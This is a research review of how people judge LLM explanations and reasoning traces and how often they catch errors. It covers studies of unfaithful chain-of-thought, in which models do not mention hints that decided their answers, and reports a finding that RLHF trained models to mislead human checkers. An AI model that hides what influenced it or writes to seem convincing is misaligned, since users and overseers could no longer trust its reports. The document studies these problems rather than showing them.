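In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the job was small, "because I have to make copies" worked nearly as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. Researchers call a reason that conveys no information placebic. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested such explanations in an app that recommended meals, and people reported similar trust whether the explanations were placebic or real. With only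 30 participants in three groups, the study was far too small to show that the two kinds of explanation win trust equally well.

A larger experiment measured how explanations affect people's decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The agreement rates in the table are the researchers' figures, while d′ and acceptance bias are calculated with the formulas in the previous section.

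| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The wrong answers to these questions sounded more likely than the right ones. The comparisons between rows are still informative.

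Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Acceptance bias clearly rose. The change in d′ was 0.17, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so it could well be zero. This looks like the pattern for length, except that these explanations contained relevant facts and still did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

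### Narratives and persuasive writing

If reasons of any kind make people more accepting, better-written ones might do so even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants saw a short profile and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read its explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, so length was unlikely to account for any difference in their effects.

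Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive writing would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. The results supported neither hypothesis. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further and, if anything, lowered it. The researchers suggest that readers may have found the most persuasive versions unconvincing, and they found exaggerated and manipulative language in those versions when they analyzed the text.

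Following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't improve people's accuracy, possibly because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was smaller among those who read an explanation. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it should be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

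*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) also reports null results for accuracy, but it used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of non-expert human readers. In one task, the models judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. They were right 41.7% of the time with only the relevant data and 39.2% when they also had a narrative explaining it. The margin of error is wide enough that the narrative could have improved accuracy by a useful amount or reduced it substantially.

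Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence and, based on a test with placebic text, that this effect comes from the presence of text and not its content. The electricity task offers little support for the first claim. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without the narrative and 3.92 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is also an open question whether people respond to narratives as the two models tested did.

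### Why convincing text convinces

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. People tend to find claims more believable when they are easy to take in, and language models write very readable prose. Kim and colleagues argue that readers who lack time or expertise will fall back on surface cues such as fluency. Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants used length as a shortcut instead of examining the reasons.

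This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied fluency alone, and some results don't fit. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 64.5% of all answers after reading R1's rambling raw traces and 66% after reading V3's tidy one-sided arguments, but they called the tidy arguments helpful far more often. Fluency may affect how much people like an explanation more than whether they accept the answer.

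A related idea is the illusion of understanding, in which readers feel they have grasped why an answer is right when they have only read something that looks like a reason. Kim and colleagues' ratings are good evidence for it. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, people rated how well it had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With no explanation, the ratings were below 3. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question, which is among the easiest ways to expose a mistake. For wrong answers, the share who said they would ask one fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

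Training may also push models toward convincing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce more of what people preferred. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people prefer long, detailed explanations, and hypothesize that a model trained this way may learn to sound more reliable than it is. They did not test this hypothesis.

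*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well people could check a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to check the answers. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers people accepted by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The models are now old and the checkers had little time, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effect in current products. The results do show that rewarding a model for human approval can make its errors harder to spot, even if nobody intends that.

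This applies most directly to text that people grade. A reasoning trace may escape it if developers reward only the answer. DeepSeek reports that when it trained R1, the reward for helpfulness considered only the final response, though another reward encouraged the trace to stick to one language so that people could read it. That would fit with R1's messy traces. Approval training could still affect such a trace indirectly, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and habits learned in one could carry over to the other. The summaries and post-hoc explanations that most users read are ordinary model output, which approval training does shape.

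Steyvers and colleagues also hypothesize that explanations sound confident because, once a model has given an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. They compare this to people who talk up an option after choosing it. This hypothesis, too, applies more to explanations than to traces, because a model writes its trace before answering and so has no answer to support yet, unless something in the prompt has already settled it, as the teacher's figure did in the jacket example.

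### Sources and visible contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources were the only addition that clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement by about 6 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10 when the answer was wrong. People also spent some extra time on each question.

Sources helped less when an answer already had an explanation, which is the more important case because most chatbots explain their answers. With sources added, agreement with wrong answers fell from 82.8% to 76.9%, agreement with right answers barely changed, and the improvement in d′ was within the margin of error.

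One reason may be that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or suspicious to begin with. The sources in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, whereas Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots gave inaccurate sources or made them up. A made-up source might reassure a reader who doesn't open it, since several participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

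Contradictions can also make readers less likely to accept a wrong answer. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by figures that put it at about half (213 million out of 430 million). People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. But the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, which happened to appear in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so the difference may be partly due to the questions involved.

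None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers people would reject because of one. Sun and colleagues' results give some idea. One of their flawed rationales put Miami in California, then placed it on the Atlantic and correctly concluded that it isn't on the West Coast. Across all questions, acceptance fell from 94% with a sound rationale to 86% with a flawed one. If the answers were all correct, as they seem to have been, people accepted eight fewer correct answers in every hundred when the rationale was flawed. It is sensible to distrust an answer because its reasoning is flawed, but readers who do so will sometimes reject a correct answer.

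### Arguments for both sides

A model can also generate an argument against its own answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of help: Wikipedia passages, an explanation from GPT-3.5 with its verdict, both of these, or a "contrastive" pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

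The table shows the share of people whose verdict matched GPT-3.5's when GPT-3.5 was right and when it was wrong. People who saw only the claim, only the passages or the contrastive pair did not see GPT-3.5's verdict, so their matches don't show that they accepted it. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| What participants saw with the claim | Matched when GPT-3.5 was right | Matched when it was wrong | d′ | Acceptance bias |
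|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Si and colleagues found that contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, reduced overreliance. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, 56% of people's judgments were correct with the contrastive pair and 35% with the single explanation. But when it was right, the contrastive pair lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. People who read both sides agreed with the AI less often, but they were no better at telling when it was right, since d′ is almost identical for the two formats. Palod and colleagues also found that people accepted both right and wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

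Whether showing two explanations instead of one helps overall depends on how often the model is right. The switch raised readers' accuracy by 21 points when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims. With a more accurate model, the switch would do more harm, unless accepting a wrong answer is much more damaging than rejecting a right one.

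With only 16 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in d′ is about half a point, so the contrastive format could help people discriminate somewhat more or less than it appears to here. GPT-3.5's weaknesses also made the format more helpful. In about a quarter of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both explanations supported the same side, because the model had failed to argue for the false position. A model that could argue well for any position would remove that clue.

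People did about as well with the Wikipedia passages alone as with anything else, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute when they had only an explanation. Adding an explanation to the passages saved no time and made people agree with GPT-3.5 more, whether it was right or wrong.

### Counter-arguments, pauses and answering first

Constant counter-arguments make people doubt good answers along with bad ones, so Srinivasan and Thomason showed them only to people who highly trusted the AI. Doctors in the study diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and the other participants answered science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they learned whether their answers and the AI's were right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

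Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted an AI diagnosis they disagreed with. They switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They still rejected a correct one 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust rose above 8, the AI added a counter-argument, a reason it might be mistaken. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% across the three versions of the experiment and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Unlike the contrastive explanations, it doesn't seem to have made people miss right answers. Total errors, counting both switches to wrong advice and refusals of right advice, fell by 19% to 36%. For the total to fall that far in every version, people must also have refused less of the right advice in at least some of them. Showing counter-arguments all the time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident,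 highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the counter-arguments, because people who got one also had more to read and think about than people who saw only a prediction and a number. Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final decision, with no counter-argument, also reduced overreliance, so slowing down may account for part of the benefit.

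A smaller test used real model reasoning. Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, reasoned through each science question ten times, and its most common answer became its recommendation. People with high trust also saw reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Their overreliance was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% for highly trusting people who saw no such reasoning. Dissenting reasoning appears more often when the model is uncertain, so its presence gives readers some evidence about whether the answer is right, which is an advantage over asking a model to argue against itself.

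Using any of this in a product would require knowing how much each user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted it after every problem. Even their best methods for inferring trust from the interactions were poor at detecting when it was high or low. Their participants also found out right away whether an answer was correct, which most users don't.

All of these participants answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps. Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), as one of several ways to make people think before relying on an AI. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. The doctors who switched to wrong diagnoses had already committed to their own, so answering first doesn't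 always prevent overreliance.

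## How often readers notice a faulty step

Researchers plant an error in a reasoning trace and ask people to find it. This measures how closely people read the reasoning, which acceptance rates don't show.

### Detection, localization and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that readers flag as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that they flag. As with the acceptance rates, d′ is the difference z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

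Error localization means picking out the step that contains the error. Suppose a reader sees ten flawed traces, flags eight as flawed and names the right step in six. Her localization rate is 60% if it counts all the flawed traces, or 75% if it counts only the ones she flagged, which leaves out the two she missed.

### Why a believable conclusion hides a bad argument

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. One example is the argument "All birds have two legs. Penguins have two legs. So penguins are birds." Every sentence is true, so the flaw is easy to miss. If "penguins" is replaced with "humans", it becomes obvious that the conclusion doesn't follow. In the jacket example, a reader who already knows that the discount is 28% has little reason to question the invented rule that registers round down by 2.

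Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may examine an argument properly only when they dislike its conclusion, which should make them better at telling good arguments from bad ones in those cases. Or they may have an acceptance bias, where a believable conclusion makes them readier to call any argument sound but doesn't change how well they tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Planted errors in moral reasoning

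In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 American crowd workers one item each. Each item consisted of an image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The situations came from MORALISE, a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable, and the model's verdict matched the label in half of the items.

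GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it unchanged and planted one error in the rest by deleting a step that the verdict depended on, rewriting a step to contradict an earlier one, or adding a detail that was in neither the image nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

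| Planted error | Flagged | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People flagged about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only four in ten omissions. Omissions lowered trust by less than half a point, compared with about a point for invented details.

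Omissions seem to have lowered trust so little mainly because few people noticed them. Across all the flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 among people who flagged an error and 3.12 among those who missed it, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error. If those two averages held for every type of error, trust would average about 2.7 after an omission and 2.3 after a contradiction, based on how often people noticed each. The actual averages were 2.86 and 2.33. This doesn't prove that noticing an error lowered trust, since people who already disliked the verdict may have been quicker to report one.

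Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing it with the image, but an omission gives them nothing to compare. People also routinely leave obvious premises out of arguments and expect listeners to fill them in. For example, someone who says "She's crying, so stop teasing her" hasn't stated that it is wrong to make people cry. Park and colleagues accept that some of the steps they deleted may have been too obvious for their absence to count as a failure, so readers may be better at noticing important omissions than the 39.4% figure suggests.

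Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common error in real model reasoning, which would make them more dangerous. They had GPT-5.2 look for errors in reasoning written by six models, and it reported more omissions than any other kind of error. But the instructions it followed also produced false alarms on 20% of the chains with no planted error. In a follow-up check with the same instructions, 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains appeared to contain an error. That is barely above the false-alarm rate, so many of the reported omissions may not be errors.

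### The effect of the verdict

The results look quite different when they are split by whether the verdict matched the benchmark:

| Planted error | Flagged, verdict matched | Flagged, verdict didn't match | Trust, verdict matched | Trust, verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omitted step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
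| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Participants mostly shared the benchmark's moral views, so they usually disagreed with a verdict that didn't match the benchmark's. Such verdicts made them flag more reasoning as faulty, whether or not it contained a planted error. Their d′ was no higher than with verdicts they agreed with. It was about 1.5 compared with 1.9 for contradictions, and 0.6 compared with 1.3 for omissions. Each percentage came from roughly 100 people, so the apparent drop in d′ may be chance. Disagreeing with a verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error, but nothing here suggests that it made them better at finding one.

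However, the reasoning with no planted error was free only of the three types of error the researchers checked for. If the benchmark's label was right, the 27% who objected to reasoning for the opposite verdict may have spotted a bad moral premise. Counting their objections as false alarms would make d′ look too low.

In Park and colleagues' study, trust and agreement rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.82), and the verdict mattered more than the reasoning. But even when the verdict matched the benchmark, an invented detail cut trust from 4.45 to 3.02, so their conclusion that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless" of flaws in the reasoning is too strong.

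The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people missed an omission and still reported high agreement or trust. The main text gives an overall rate of 27.5%, while the appendix gives 42% when the verdict matched the benchmark and 35% when it didn't. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates in both of its parts, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. In both the main text and the appendix, the rate for omissions is well above the rates for the other two types of error.

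### What a confident tone did

The researchers also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps" to hedge and "definitely" and "obvious" to sound confident. People flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. Confident wording swayed people in the experiments by Steyvers and Sun and their colleagues, but those used factual questions. People may rely less on a model's tone when they have their own opinion about the answer.

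Park and colleagues say that a confident tone makes people notice fewer errors. However, these percentages appear to include the chains with no planted error, because they average about 46%, whereas people flagged about 58% of the flawed chains. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The effect was reportedly largest for omissions, so a confident tone probably did hide some real errors, but the totals don't show that people became worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

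### Six formats for short traces

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the traces. The plain format just had the model reason step by step, while Plan-and-Solve had it write a plan and then carry it out. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors and named any step they thought was faulty. They then chose the format they found most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

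| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Right step named | Sound traces flagged | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Ordered subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
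| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The paper reports that readers located the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed plain step-by-step traces (21 of 22) and 57.1% of flawed Plan-and-Solve traces (12 of 21), counting only traces in which a reader picked a step. Out of all 24 flawed traces in each format, the rates are 87.5% and 50%. The gap is still wide at 37.5 points, with a margin of error of about 24 points.

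That margin accounts for chance differences between readers but not between errors. Each of these two formats had only six flawed traces, each with its own planted error. If two or three of the errors in Plan-and-Solve were unusually hard to locate, they could explain much of the gap. The format may also make it harder to tell where an error begins, since a mistake in the plan can reappear when the model carries it out.

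The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The reported rates of 7.7% for plain text and 19.2% for Plan-and-Solve differ by only three judgments. The pooled rate for the three formats with plans, subquestions or templates is 19%, against 12% for the other three, and that difference is also within the margin of error. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format by only two votes. So there is some evidence that Plan-and-Solve makes errors harder to locate, but little evidence that people systematically prefer formats that mislead them.

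People flagged at least 92% of flawed reasoning traces in every format, though this counts "I cannot determine" as a flag. Understanding the error was harder. When people correctly located the faulty step, they described the error correctly in only 10 of 21 cases in plain text and in none of the 12 cases in Plan-and-Solve.

### Interactive layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed readers the same reasoning on screen in different ways. Each of the 125 undergraduates judged ten solutions to grade-school math problems and named the faulty step in any they thought were wrong. The solutions had four to seven steps.

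One group read plain text. The others used one of three interactive layouts: highlighted text, lines resembling computer code, or a diagram connecting each quantity to the ones calculated from it. All three layouts listed the problem's key numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity its own color.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
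| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. A layout that only made people more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. The localization results are better evidence, because they required people to identify the faulty step. They suggest that the layouts, especially the diagram, helped people find errors. The differences in time were not statistically reliable.

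Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, to two decimal places, for accuracy, localization and time, which is probably a copying error. Their separate comparisons of each layout with plain text still favor the layouts on accuracy and localization, but the analysis is worth checking.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those for Plan-and-Solve, because a plan gives the reader more text to check, whereas colors and a list of key numbers make it easier to compare the same steps with the problem. With plain text, students named the faulty step about 66% of the time here, compared with 87.5% in Lim and colleagues' experiment. The solutions here were somewhat longer and contained nine types of error, including missing steps, so neither figure is a general rate for readers of plain text.

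### Why long traces are different

The traces in Lim and colleagues' experiment averaged 3.8 steps, but reasoning models can write far more. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of over 15,000 tokens on math questions for one small DeepSeek model. That is very roughly 11,000 words, which would take most of an hour to read.

Readers are more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer trace. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% on traces of about four steps is about 2% per step. If a reader checked 200 sound steps with the same suspicion, and her mistakes were independent, she would wrongly doubt at least one step about 98% of the time. To avoid this, she would have to be less suspicious of each step, which would make her miss more real errors.

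She would probably skim instead, so she would need to know which steps deserve attention. Even in the short traces, Lim and colleagues found little agreement about which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Long traces also contain mistakes that the model later corrects. Felder and colleagues used a trace in which DeepSeek R1 worked out how many hair clips someone sold in two months, and 65% of the steps checked or refined the solution. An early wrong calculation may do no harm, so the reader has to remember it and work out whether any later step still depends on it. Planting a single error in a four-step trace doesn't test whether readers can do this.

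A better layout can make long traces easier to follow. Felder and colleagues had 18 people read R1's traces as raw text and in two visual layouts, which grouped the steps into phases and summarized each one. People's descriptions of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout and 1 with the raw text. But they planted no errors in the traces, and nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in every format because the problems were easy. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the summaries, which could hide an error.

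### When readers do catch errors

Readers did best with a few steps that they could check themselves. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, d′ was about 2.8 for plain step-by-step text, compared with 0.75 to 1.5 in the moral scenarios. Much of that difference probably comes from the subject, since redoing a sum is easier than showing that a moral argument has skipped a premise. The participants, the planted errors and the wording of the questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

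In all three experiments with planted errors, the researchers asked people to look for an error. Most chatbot users aren't asked to do this, and they probably notice fewer errors.

Knowing what kind of error to look for may also help. Park and colleagues tested this only on AI readers, whose abilities may differ from people's. The AI caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. It caught 79% when given definitions of the three error types, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When told specifically to check for a missing premise, it caught 90%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 50%. A checklist might help people in the same way, but only with the errors it lists, and an influence that no step mentions would be easy to leave off.

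## Why readers miss an influence the trace leaves out

A careful enough reader can find a wrong step because it appears in the trace. Checking the steps won't reveal an omitted cause, which is something that influenced the answer but that the trace never mentions. In the jacket example, the rule that registers round down by 2 is a wrong step, and the teacher's figure is an omitted cause.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, deleting a step left a gap in the argument, which some readers noticed. Omitting a cause may not leave a gap, because the argument can be complete without it.

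The student typed the teacher's figure herself, so she might suspect that it influenced the answer, but she can't tell from the prompt alone whether it did. Readers often haven't even seen everything the model read, such as a long document or a web page it looked up.

### The hint test

Researchers can study the influences a trace leaves out by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. In some prompts, someone suggested an answer. In others, the correct option in every worked example was (A). These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

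The usual version of the test now has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgment rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 whose trace acknowledges the hint. Researchers often call it the faithfulness rate, although *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint.

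Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not take a long, thorough-looking trace as a sign that the hint had been disclosed.

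### Seventy silent traces

A hypothetical example shows what a reader can and can't learn from the test. A researcher gives a model 200 questions. Without a cue, the model picks a particular wrong option on 20 of them. When she adds a cue pointing to that option, the model picks it on 80, and 10 of those 80 traces mention the cue.

At most 20 of the 80 answers would have been the same without the cue, so the cue changed at least 60. Even if all 10 traces that mention the cue are among those 60, at least 50 of the 70 silent traces argue for an answer that the cue produced. (This assumes that the model would give the same answers if she repeated the test. In practice answers vary, so she would want several runs of each question.)

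A reader who knows these totals can conclude that the cue probably decided the answer in any one of the 70 silent traces. But the trace itself doesn't show whether it is one of the 50 rationalizations or one of the 20 honest mistakes. Looking for errors doesn't help, because all 70 traces argue for a wrong answer and so contain a false claim or a step that doesn't follow. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look up what the model answered on each question without the cue.

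If a hint points to the right answer, a trace that doesn't mention it may contain no mistakes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. Without a hint, the model got an algebra problem wrong, choosing E. With a hint toward the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Readers can't tell from the derivation whether the hint helped the model find a correct method or the model built the argument around an answer it already had.

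Models may also mention hints toward right answers less often than hints toward wrong ones. In Cornish and Rogers's experiment on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most hint tests use misleading hints, so their results may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in cases like the teacher's correct 28%.

### Newer measurements

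*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the option the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7% of the traces did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

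DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 39% in the 2025 test. The increase doesn't show that R1 became more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgment were broader, and the hosted version of the model may have changed.

Young scored the same traces a second way. A program searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, three other models voted on whether the trace contained an acknowledgment.

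| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the traces apparently mentioned the professor, but in many of them Claude didn't find that the answer depended on that opinion. A trace could note what the professor thinks, claim to work the problem out independently, and arrive at the professor's answer. A reader would then see the opinion mentioned without learning that it had decided the answer.

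The relative rankings in the table differ between the two methods, although Young maintains that they are stable. Traces acknowledged the professor hint most often by one method and second least often by the other. Among the models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by Claude's judgment and first by the other method.

Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hints, because models sometimes change their answers when a prompt changes in any way. Young's sixth hint had no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, and the models switched to that option in 186 of roughly 6,000 runs. If about as many switches happened by chance with every hint, chance would account for 29% of the 650 switches for the "gave this answer before" hint. Excluding those switches would raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

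Readers who see only the final answer miss far more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 hint-driven cases for keywords related to the hint. In 55.4% of them the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. These readers would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases. Keyword searches also count passing mentions, so probably fewer than a third of the answers disclosed the hint's influence.

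*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 leading models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of trials overall. Rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had few trials. The overall rate isn't comparable with Young's figure because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to disclose. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed the rate.

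When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it when asked. Its answer doesn't show whether it noticed the hint while writing its reasoning.

When told in advance to report hints, all the models did so, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these apparent false reports may be scoring errors, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a statement that there were no hints as a report of one.

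How a cue reaches the model also affects whether the trace mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on cues about a person's preferences, placed either in the user's message or in a tool return, the text a model gets back when it calls another program. All 15 models followed cues without mentioning them more often when the cues came from a tool. They also usually did so more often when a preference was implied than when it was stated outright. Readers are least likely to know about these cues, since many users never look at what a tool returned.

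Results are more encouraging for hints that take work to decode. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid the suggested answer in problems such as long multiplications and logic puzzles. For all eleven models and every type of puzzle, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 30%, even when the model could solve the puzzle without writing anything down. A hint such as a professor's opinion needs no decoding, so a model has less need to write about it.

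### What readers make of false explanations

The hint test shows that traces leave causes out, but only a study with human readers can show whether people notice. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting help with headlines from an AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions, which came with various kinds of explanation or none. For some suggestions, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation of its choice.

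When people rated each response separately, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust, which averaged close to 4 out of 5, but they placed responses with deliberately false explanations lower when ranking them side by side. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading replies by comparison but are poor at catching them in isolation. Most chatbot users see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use.

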